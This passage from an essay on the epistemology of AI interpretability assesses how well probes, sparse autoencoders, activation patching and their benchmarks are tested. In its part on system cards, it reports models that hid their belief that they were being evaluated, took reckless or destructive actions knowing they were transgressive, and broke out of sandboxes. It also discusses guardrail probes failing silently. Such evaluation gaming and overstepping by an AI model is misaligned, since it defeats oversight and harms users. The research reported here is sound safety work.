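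Forensic dentists defended the practice in the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*. They agreed with parts of the review but said that it made broad generalisations the facts did not support, and that it should have drawn on more experts in their field. They have a point insofar as some of the evidence is indirect. The study of 100 injuries, for instance, measured only whether examiners agreed, not whether they were right. But if examiners disagree about whether an injury is a bite mark, some of them must be mistaken, and the people who rely on the practice need evidence that it works. Many courts have not demanded such evidence. A 2024 American Bar Association article described courts as still willing to use bite-mark testimony and urged them to follow the scientific guidance instead.

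We cannot infer how often old practices fail from one case, especially one that people write about because it failed. But the case does show that a practice can meet one of the two conditions in Koons's theory, openness to revision, without meeting the other, constant testing. Nobody had declared bite-mark comparison unrevisable, and the professional board did revise its rules. By 2018 the rules no longer allowed an examiner to say that a set of teeth "matched" a mark, only that the examiner could or could not exclude the teeth. Yet for decades the practice went without the constant testing that would have made its survival count as evidence.

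### Many uses and few tests

The users of an interpretability method could also mistake repeated use for testing. Suppose a company runs a probe for lying on every conversation its assistant has, and nobody checks the results. Even after a million conversations, the company would have no evidence that the probe works. A use counts as a test only if somebody checks the result in a way that would reveal a mistake.

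Even checked results may be worth less than their number suggests. Suppose the shop checks 10,000 of them, and the researcher who built the probe wants to estimate how accurate it would be in shops generally. Results from one shop tend to be right or wrong together, because its customers complain about similar products and its records have the same format. If ρ is the correlation between any two results from the same shop, then n results from one shop are worth about

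n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

results that each come from a different shop. If ρ is 0.25, which is again an invented figure, her 10,000 results are worth about four. The same number spread evenly over a hundred shops would be worth nearly 400.

AI agents make the difference between using a method and testing it more important. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to choose and run its own experiments. Barez and colleagues describe agents that use probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods as tools. An agent could easily use a method more often in a week than the method's inventors did in three years.

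Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it six circuits that human researchers had already explained in published work. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The agent had to work out what each component did by proposing hypotheses, running experiments such as activation patching, and revising its hypotheses to fit the results. It used its tools 6,382 times, about 14 times per analysis of a component. Another language model then judged how well its explanations matched the published ones, and the agent seemed competitive with human experts.

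This should not be counted as 6,382 pieces of evidence for the tools, because the agent took the tools' results as evidence about the components and in most cases had nothing else to compare them with. The agreement with human researchers is better evidence, but Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised the published findings for at least one of the tasks, and that it could guess others from superficial clues. To that extent, the agent would have agreed with the experts even if its tools had been useless. Letting the agent choose its experiments also brought no consistent benefit. A simpler system that had to explain one fixed set of experimental results in a single attempt did about as well.

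The most informative result came from a disagreement over one component, which earlier researchers had described as a "previous-token head", meaning that at each token it attends mainly to the token before. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues examined the component on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. This was a real test of the published label, because the result could have supported it. The agent deserves some credit for raising the doubt, but the evidence against the label came from a separate check on new material.

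Automated use can also test the tools if some agents have to work without them. Barez and colleagues point out that agents can investigate a model from its behaviour alone, so researchers can check whether agents with access to the model's internals do any better. They report that current tools for examining internals, such as activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations in ordinary language, give agents no clear gains. A few dozen such comparisons would be better evidence about a tool than any amount of use without a comparison.

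### Failures that take time to appear

A defender of Alston could reply that researchers cannot fully test a new method, because some conditions in which it would fail do not exist yet. A roof may pass every inspection in its first summer and still collapse under the first heavy snow. For interpretability methods, the obvious danger is that they will fail when developers change the models.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag a prompt as harmful when its score reaches a chosen threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or the threshold. They made 18 comparisons, in two groups of nine. In the first group, the rate of false alarms at least doubled in eight comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled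 in two and fell by half or more in one. In the worst of the 18 comparisons, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. Shire and Kim caution that the groups differed both in the kind of update and in how the model received the prompts, so the difference between their results has no single obvious cause.

A common check on probes would have missed this. It measures the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking of the prompts stays the same, but some harmless prompts now reach the threshold. Under published criteria based on this measure, none of the 18 probes counted as out of date. The probe's owner could have repeated the check after every update and seen the probe pass each time without learning anything about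 its false alarms.

Further training can damage a probe much more severely. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes whose performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 more training steps. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 after the model was trained with rewards for good code. When the researchers fitted a new probe at each stage, the score fell only to 0.792, about half as much. A particular probe may therefore fail after an update even though the procedure for making probes still works fairly well, so the track record of either is uncertain evidence about the other.

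These failures require a change in the model, but researchers don't have to wait for their own model to change. Shire and Kim used pairs of models that developers had already released, so they learned from 16 updates at once what someone with a single model might have taken years to discover. They also found that resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts returned the false alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first group.

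The defender is still right about unforeseen changes, since nobody can plan a test for them. If a method had worked on twenty successive kinds of model over fifty years, it would have worked under many conditions that its inventors could not have foreseen, and this would be better evidence than the same number of tests planned in one afternoon on one model. But it would be evidence mainly for the general procedure. A particular probe's success on last year's model is a reason to trust it on this year's only if the update didn't change whatever the probe relies on. Before the manager of the shop trusts a probe because it has worked for five years, he should ask when somebody last checked it, and on which version of the assistant.

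## How widely interpretability methods are shared, and what disagreement does

Alston's argument from persistence depends on both how many people use a practice and how long it has lasted. Interpretability methods have not lasted for generations, but some have spread quickly, and a defender could hope that wide use partly makes up for their short history. Whether it does depends on what the users agree about and whether they reached their views independently.

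### Who uses the methods

A beginner can take up interpretability without joining a laboratory. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) points out that the research needs fewer resources than work in other fields and that open online communities have driven much of it. The paper mentions ARENA, a public training curriculum, and forums and chat servers where beginners can ask experts questions. Bau Labs, a leading laboratory, runs ARBOR, a project where people post research questions, find collaborators and share partial results. Other researchers have built leaderboards for comparing methods, and Barez and colleagues released code notebooks with their survey so that readers can reproduce some key findings.

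Newcomers get plenty of teaching, but Alston's requirement also includes correction by experienced users, which is less consistent. According to Lan and colleagues, the existing courses and guides explain how to do experiments but not how to audit a finished study. Experienced researchers do correct one another, but often in chat replies or threads that later newcomers won't find.

AI developers have also begun to use the methods to assess new models, and they publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of being in a test and then running evaluations, including tests for deception. An experiment like this can show whether a model behaves well only because it represents its situation as a test.

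In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied a newer method to the same model before its release. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and the researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation accurate. They found cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

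Anthropic used SAE features on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that model's system card, describes software that flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. In one episode, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. If the percentile is taken over the transcripts themselves, the software will flag about one in a hundred regardless of what the model did, so somebody still has to read them. Here the feature mainly helped people decide where to look. They could see the workaround in the transcript, but the claim that the model represented guilt depended on the label, and the summary mentions that the feature responds to words such as "dishonest".

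Anthropic relied more heavily on an interpretability finding in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals and that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The claim about awareness describes what was happening inside the model rather than just directing readers to a transcript, and it makes the behaviour look worse than an honest mistake would.

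The newest example is less specific about the role of interpretability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 suspected it was in a test more often than earlier Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Anthropic nevertheless judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. Readers can't tell from this list how much the interpretability research affected the judgment.

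These cards show that at least one leading developer, Anthropic, now relies on the methods for some of its public claims about its models. But Anthropic's researchers developed several of the methods, including the one for generating descriptions of activations, so adoption by a rival company would be better evidence that people outside the inventors' circle share them.

### What the users agree about

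Two researchers who both use activation patching agree that it is worth using, but they may disagree about how to use it. Even if they use it exactly the same way, they may disagree about whether its results are true.

Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of a model's components. Suppose a researcher patches two components of the shop's assistant, A and B, in two conversations. In the first, patching A raises the log-odds of a refusal from −4 to 0, which raises the probability from about 2 to 50 per cent. In the second, patching B raises the log-odds from −6 to −1, which raises the probability from about 0.2 to 27 per cent. Neither patch has any effect in the other conversation. B ranks higher by log-odds (a rise of 5 against 4), but A ranks higher by probability (a rise of 48 percentage points against 27). Two researchers who agree on all these numbers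 could therefore publish opposite conclusions about which component matters more.

Lan and colleagues say that interpretability has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach to checking studies. They do not blame anyone for this, since they think a new field benefits from starting out flexible, but they would like interpretability researchers to develop their own guidelines. Biologists faced a similar problem with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and in 2001 they listed the minimum that anyone publishing a microarray experiment should report.

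Researchers could all agree on a procedure without believing its results. If a thousand researchers used an SAE only as a source of hypotheses, perhaps none of them would form beliefs simply by reading its labels. Course enrolments and software downloads can therefore greatly overstate how many people share a doxastic practice.

### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Lan and colleagues' main example of disagreement concerns small networks that learn group operations. A group operation is a rule for combining any two members of a set to get another member, subject to a few conditions. For example, shuffling five cards in one way and then in another gives the same result as some single shuffle. Researchers can train a network to output that single shuffle given the other two, and then try to work out how it computes the answer.

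In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues proposed instead that the networks sort shuffles into classes called cosets and work out the answer from those. Both papers passed peer review. According to Lan and colleagues, the two accounts had no common framework until Wu and colleagues provided one in a third paper in 2025. Each account turned out to be partly correct, and differences in experimental method had prevented a direct comparison.

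A simple case shows how two explanations of this kind can overlap. A shuffle is even if it takes an even number of swaps and odd if it takes an odd number. Combining two even or two odd shuffles makes an even one, and combining one of each makes an odd one. Suppose part of a network tracks whether shuffles are even or odd as they are combined. One researcher could say that it sorts shuffles into two classes. Another could say that it assigns 1 to even shuffles and −1 to odd ones and multiplies, so that two odd shuffles give (−1) × (−1) = 1, the value for an even shuffle. Both descriptions predict the same result for every pair of shuffles.

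The dispute shows how little peer review settles. Reviewers accepted two accounts that seemed to contradict each other, even though the networks were tiny and the researchers knew exactly what rule the networks had learned. In a large language model, a conflict like this could go unnoticed for much longer because fewer people would study the same mechanism. But the case is also mildly encouraging. The researchers' methods had revealed something real both times, and their main mistake was about how much of the network their findings explained. Other researchers sorted this out within about two years.

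### Assumptions that researchers leave unstated

Such conflicts are easier to resolve if researchers say what has to be true for their experiments to support their conclusions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these conditions identification assumptions, an idea they take from economics. For example, an economist who claims a training scheme raised wages is expected to say why she thinks the people who joined would not have earned more anyway. Readers who disagree then know which assumption to dispute.

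Activation patching also relies on assumptions, for example that the patch does not activate a normally inactive pathway. Lin and Liu describe a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the direction that seemed to represent a known feature changed the model's behaviour as expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect, so the change in behaviour was not enough to show that the model used the first direction.

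Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods. None had a section devoted to its identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Three examined how sensitive their conclusions were to some assumption, but none ran a test that could have shown one to be false. Five treated success on some measure, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without separately explaining why the inference was valid. Only two clearly distinguished success on a measure from the justification for a causal claim, and both were papers about how methods fail.

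A larger audit of 30 papers gave similar results but is much weaker evidence. Two people coded the papers from titles, abstracts and a few other details. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any paper, but an abstract would rarely mention such a section, so this is little evidence about what the papers contain. They found that 19 papers substituted a measure of success for a statement of assumptions under a strict rule for settling the coders' disagreements, and 26 did under a permissive one.

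The coders also had trouble agreeing on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57 per cent of the papers. Cohen's κ corrects such a figure for lucky agreement:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. Here κ was 0.26, which means that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42 per cent of the papers. Lin and Liu take the low figure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could also be a sign that the coding rules were unclear.

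They are open about most of these limits. One person coded the first ten papers, the samples were not random, and they do not claim to know how common the problem is in the field. The full-text audit still shows that several prominent papers left readers to work out the assumptions. Two readers may therefore accept the same conclusion on different assumptions, which makes their agreement less informative, though it does not make the conclusion false.

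### Six research programmes

Barez and colleagues sort current research into six orientations. *Pragmatic* researchers choose whatever work seems most likely to make AI safer, even if it does not involve looking inside a model. *Ambitious* researchers want to reverse-engineer models completely, because they think partial understanding cannot rule out hidden dangers. Researchers in *developmental* interpretability try to explain mathematically how a model's abilities form during training, while those working on *interpretability across time* try to predict and change what training will produce. *Introspective* researchers train models to explain themselves, and researchers in *automated* interpretability use software, including other AI models, to do much of the searching and labelling.

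Many of these differences are about what is worth doing. An engineer who wants a dam to hold and a geologist who wants to know how the valley formed may accept all of each other's measurements. Barez and colleagues say that no orientation is best for every purpose and that researchers can combine different orientations.

But the orientations also set different standards for success. Pragmatic researchers count it as a success that they could suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated and then observe its behaviour, although they had not fully explained how that awareness works. Researchers with the ambitious aim would also want to show that the mechanism is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Introspective researchers begin with a model's own account of its reasoning, which Barez and colleagues regard as weak evidence until someone checks it by other means.

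Alston held that people who check their beliefs differently are engaged in different practices. If he is right, interpretability may be several practices that share some tools. In that case, anyone who cites the size of the field to support one method is counting many people who would not accept the checks that the method's users rely on.

### The split over sparse autoencoders

Two large AI developers made different decisions about SAEs. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give fundamental research on them a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data, and found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes. It said it would keep SAEs as one tool among others.

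The result bears more directly on whether SAEs are useful than on whether their labels are true. An SAE only approximates an activation, so a classifier that uses its features can miss information that a probe finds in the activation itself. The probe could therefore outperform the classifier even if the labels were correct. But if the SAE had found the model's own concepts, one might expect a classifier built from them to generalize especially well to unfamiliar prompts. Its failure to do so is some evidence that the SAE had not found those concepts, at least for harmful intent.

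Other researchers doubted the features themselves. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. Features of the larger SAE could also be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's features, so the larger SAE may not simply be more detailed, and it is unclear which set, if either, contains the units that the model uses. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's guide to the field, describes a wider disappointment in 2024 and 2025. Different teams' maps of the same AI differed, features looked vaguer on closer inspection, and using them for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

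Anthropic still used SAE features in its work on Mythos Preview, but its priorities have also changed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the interpretability team used to focus mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that the company needs to investigate real misbehaviour by its models, and that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. For example, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

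The two companies are therefore closer than their decisions about SAEs suggest. Later in 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and several colleagues argued for the pragmatic orientation, and Anthropic's new priorities also put practical results first. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much effort SAEs deserve. A company can reasonably drop an accurate method because another works well enough and takes less effort, or keep an inaccurate one because it sometimes leads researchers to transcripts worth reading, so neither decision is a judgment on whether the labels are true.

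### Whether disagreement counts against a practice

Adams thinks disagreement means different things in different practices. If two people disagree about what they see, we can normally infer that at least one of them has misperceived. If two philosophers disagree, at least one has a false belief, but both may have done philosophy as well as anyone could. Adams adds that competence at philosophy requires being able to maintain a disagreement, whereas a person can see perfectly well without being good at arguing about what they see. He places ethics between the two, but closer to philosophy.

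Adams therefore objects when Alston calls disagreements between people "internal inconsistencies" of a practice. If a practice often led competent individuals to contradict themselves, that could be a crushing objection to it. He finds it much less clear that persistent disagreement between individuals should weigh heavily against it.

Alston accepts most of this description but not the conclusion. He argues that the disagreement that led him to concede philosophy's low reliability must also count against engaging in philosophy, so if engaging in it is rational, it is rational despite the disagreement.

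Adams seems right about competence and Alston about reliability. A philosopher may hold a false belief without deserving criticism for it. But the manager of the shop wants to know whether his assistant represents the customer as lying, and learning that two researchers did excellent work and reached opposite answers would not help him.

Perception is the better model for claims of this kind. Suppressing a certain feature either changes the assistant's reply or it doesn't, so two people who give different answers about the same experiment cannot both be right. If two methods disagree on 30 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so they make at least 30 mistakes between them and their average error rate is at least 15 per cent. Agreement doesn't limit their errors, because two methods can give the same wrong answer to every question.

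This reasoning applies only if both sides are answering the same question, and interpretability researchers sometimes are not. For a model to represent the lie, one researcher may require only that information about it be present in the activations, while another may require that the model use that information. They could agree about every experiment and differ only about what representation is. Adams's account suits this philosophical dispute. He recalls that coming to believe George Berkeley's theory that physical objects exist only in minds did not change how he saw them. Just as perception can be reliable whether or not Berkeley was right, patching experiments can be reliable whichever account of representation is correct.

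Alston's reply to Adams on religion suggests a limit to this tolerance. If people use a doctrine to test the beliefs that a practice produces, an outsider can hardly reject the doctrine and still call the practice reliable. Reading SAE labels has a doctrine of this sort, since it assumes that models represent concepts as directions that combine by addition. A researcher who rejects this assumption can accept that suppressing a direction changed the model's reply, but not that reading the labels is a reliable way to learn the model's concepts.

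How much a factual disagreement counts against a method should also depend on how long it lasts. Scientists often disagree while evidence is still coming in, and that alone is no reason to reject their methods. Further work ended the dispute about group operations, so that dispute is only weak evidence against the methods. The dispute about whether SAE features are a model's own units is more damaging, because it concerns what nearly every feature label is supposed to describe. Until it is settled, researchers should not present labels as established facts about a model, although they can still report the effects they measure.

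### Users who learned from the same people

Wide agreement would be better evidence if the people who agreed had reached their conclusions separately. Suppose two researchers are each right 80 per cent of the time about whether a model represents something, and they start from even odds. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

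0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94.

But suppose both researchers downloaded the same SAE with the same labels and read them off. They will always agree, and they will be right 80 per cent of the time, as often as one of them alone. Adding eight more researchers who use the same labels would not change that rate.

Interpretability researchers often learn from the same courses, run the same released code and study the same few open models. This makes it easier to repeat a study, and if two teams with identical code get different results, they know the code didn't cause the difference. But a mistake in a popular tool can mislead hundreds of people in the same way.

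The researchers also overlap. Of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's first audit, Atticus Geiger is an author of four and Arthur Conmy of two, and Anthropic published another two. The habit of leaving assumptions unstated may therefore have spread from fewer than ten separate places. Critics of the field overlap too. Lan and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both call for better standards of evaluation, but Michael Lan, Narmeen Fatimah Oozeer and Fazl Barez are authors of both works, so these are not two independent opinions.

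Shared field guides do little harm among birdwatchers, because a whole club can see from one bird that its guide is wrong. Interpretability researchers seldom get such a correction. Agreement between two interpretability teams would be more informative if one team trained its own SAE on different text and had the features labelled by people who had not seen the other team's labels.

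## Whether the field can detect and correct its own errors

If one faulty tool can mislead hundreds of researchers, it matters whether any of them would notice. Alston expects a practice to have an overrider system, the background beliefs and checks by which its participants reject some of its outputs. A man trying on a jacket under a shop's yellow lamps may see it as brown, but he knows such lamps distort colours, so he checks it in daylight. He still trusts his eyes about the number of buttons, because yellow light doesn't affect that. A good overrider system likewise lets people reject the outputs that are likely to be wrong and keep the rest.

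### Checks on interpretability methods

Interpretability researchers have several checks of this kind. The most common is to test a probe on held-out data. This catches a probe that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that detects angry complaints instead of lies. To catch the second kind, a researcher can change the prompts so that some customers lie politely and others tell the truth angrily.

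*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from translation. English leaves open whether "the doctor" is a man or a woman, but Spanish requires a choice. Suppose that a neuron is active whenever a model chooses the masculine form, and that in the available sentences every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. These sentences could not show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. It would be evidence of bias only if it responds to doctors, because the model would then be guessing gender from profession. New sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish the two explanations.

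Another check, the control task, tests whether a probe can learn almost anything. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who proposed such tasks in 2019, gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to recover the labels. In the parcel case, a researcher could toss a coin to label every conversation about kettles "lying" and every conversation about lamps "honest". If her probe gets 90 per cent right with the real labels and 85 per cent with the arbitrary ones, its high score is weak evidence that the model has a special representation of lying.

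To run a random baseline, a researcher removes what the method was meant to find, for example by using a network with random weights, or replaces part of the method with random numbers. If the score hardly falls, it was never good evidence that the method had found anything.

### Saliency maps

The best-known random baseline concerned saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that apparently mattered most when a network classified an image. If a network labels a photograph "goldfinch" and the map highlights the bird's outline, a viewer would naturally conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape. Researchers had used such maps for about five years when, in 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. A network with random weights cannot recognise a goldfinch, so the maps should have changed completely. But some kinds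 of map barely changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the network.

Those maps had probably convinced people because they highlighted what a person would have looked at. Researchers who followed Adams's advice to rely on what seems right would have favoured them. But the maps from some other techniques, including one of the simplest, did change when the weights did, so researchers had a reason to distrust particular techniques without giving up on saliency maps.

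### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers often use a language model both to write and to score the labels of an SAE's features. In one common scoring procedure, the model receives new passages with certain words marked and uses a feature's label to classify whether the feature was active on those words. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high average score seems to show that the SAE has found something meaningful.

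Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied Adebayo's idea to these scores. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model. These included the ordinary trained model and the same model before any training. In two other versions, they replaced trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

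They then scored 100 features from each SAE. The scores for the noise were close to chance, as expected. The scores for the trained and randomised versions differed more in the smallest models, but overlapped in the largest. Software could therefore describe the features of a randomised network, which had learned nothing, about as accurately as those of a working language model.

This is less strange than it sounds. A random network still produces similar activations each time it meets the word "refund", and a feature that is active on that word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose that the numbers standing for a token are already a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz + ε, with mostly zero strengths z and a small error ε. Multiplying by a matrix W of random weights gives

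Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the list of strengths, z, unchanged and mostly zero. An SAE could recover these strengths and score well on features that come from the text, not from anything the model learned. Real networks do more than multiply by matrices, and Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser. They leave open whether this effect matters more than the sparsity already in the input.

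They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature they calculated

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. (The choice of base 2 is only for convenience.) A feature active on "refund" alone has an H of 0, while one spread evenly over eight different tokens has an H of 3. In the trained models H rose in later layers, as it should if the features there are more abstract. In the randomised models it generally stayed low. H is a crude measure of abstractness, because a feature spread over eight unrelated words would also score 3, but it at least separates models that the standard score cannot.

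### What defenders of SAEs replied

The first version of the study had a more provocative title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an outsider asked how seriously to take this "dead salmon news". The phrase refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent brain activity because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction.

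Defenders of SAEs made two good points in the discussion. First, features active on a single token are the easiest to describe, so a random network full of them will score well. Second, Anthropic had already tried SAEs on a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Its researchers found many features for single words such as "span" and "file" but could not make much sense of the others, and they concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would. One commenter was willing to bet that the features of random networks would be much worse than those of trained models, and blamed the result on how people evaluate SAEs.

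The measurements of H support the first point. But that point defends SAEs, not the scores people had been using as evidence for them. Anthropic's test is also limited, since it used a single layer and Heap and colleagues found the overlap mainly in much larger models. By the published version, the two sides' positions had become similar. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned, and their new title attributes the problem to the metrics.

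### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. They tested four types of SAE under favorable conditions, including giving them the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

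They measured reconstruction quality by explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the total variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which helps to explain how the reconstruction could be so good. Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2. The commonest 9 per cent of features therefore account for about

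1 − 10^(−0.09 × 4.3) ≈ 0.59

of all the occasions on which any feature is active. An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well by finding these and approximating the rest. If the feature that matters in the parcel case is a rare one, such as lying about a delivery, good reconstruction is little reason to think that the SAE has found it. Nor was uneven frequency the only problem. When every feature was equally common, one of the unsuccessful types still explained about 67 per cent of the variance while recovering 3 features out of 3,200, although TopK recovered nearly all of them.

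Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, mainly on activations from Gemma-2-2B. In the first kind, they fixed each feature's direction at random and trained only the encoder, the part that decides when a feature is active. In the second, they trained the directions too, but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In the third, they fixed the encoder at random, except for its activity thresholds, and trained the directions. The best partly random SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on three popular tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

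Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether changing features alters one fact and leaves others alone. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. The headline figures do not all come from the same partly random SAE, however, as these averages for one type of SAE show:

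| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline does well on everything. The baseline that nearly matches the ordinary SAE on probing does badly on editing, and the one that matches it on editing is clearly worse on probing. Across the models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues compared, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. There were only three training runs of each kind, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected in the other comparisons.

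The second baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8r + 0.6v, where r is the random start and v is any direction at right angles to it. Training can set v freely, so the result can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The limit prevents a direction from lining up closely with a true feature, but it still allows substantial learning.

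A defender could add that a feature's label depends mostly on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder was free to learn in the first two baselines, so the features unsurprisingly remained easy to label. The third baseline is a harder test of labels, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 in one type of SAE.

The editing score has a different weakness. It averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score close to 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or about 0.5 overall. In a later layer of Gemma, the ordinary and partly random SAEs all scored between 0.49 and 0.52. They may have scored the same only because neither could edit anything. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about the tests than about SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are "not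 a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Testing the tests

Researchers choose between SAE designs partly by their scores on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests that includes versions of the three above. Chanin, one of SAEBench's creators, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked scores as SAEs trained, and compared scores with the ground truth on artificial activations.

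Two measures failed badly. For *spurious correlation removal*, researchers train a classifier on deliberately biased examples, such as male doctors only, then remove the SAE features associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For *targeted probe perturbation*, they remove the features most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and check that this damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for others.

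When the researchers removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell as SAEs trained. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes SAEs worse. On the artificial activations, Chanin included a perfect SAE that contained the true features and identified exactly when each was active. At the usual setting, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. With 500 features removed, SAEs that had found the true directions better tended to get lower scores on this metric (rank correlation −0.64). Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with the truth at its usual setting.

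The score was also very noisy at some settings. If s is the standard deviation of a score over five runs, scores from two single runs have to differ by about 3.93s before we can be reasonably confident that the difference is not due to the random seed. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094 and the required difference was 0.083, so one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another to meet it.

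The most reliable measure was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it separated variants of the same design poorly. When Chanin trained four variants three times each, only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished differences between the variants from chance differences between training runs. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to whether an SAE recovers the true features.

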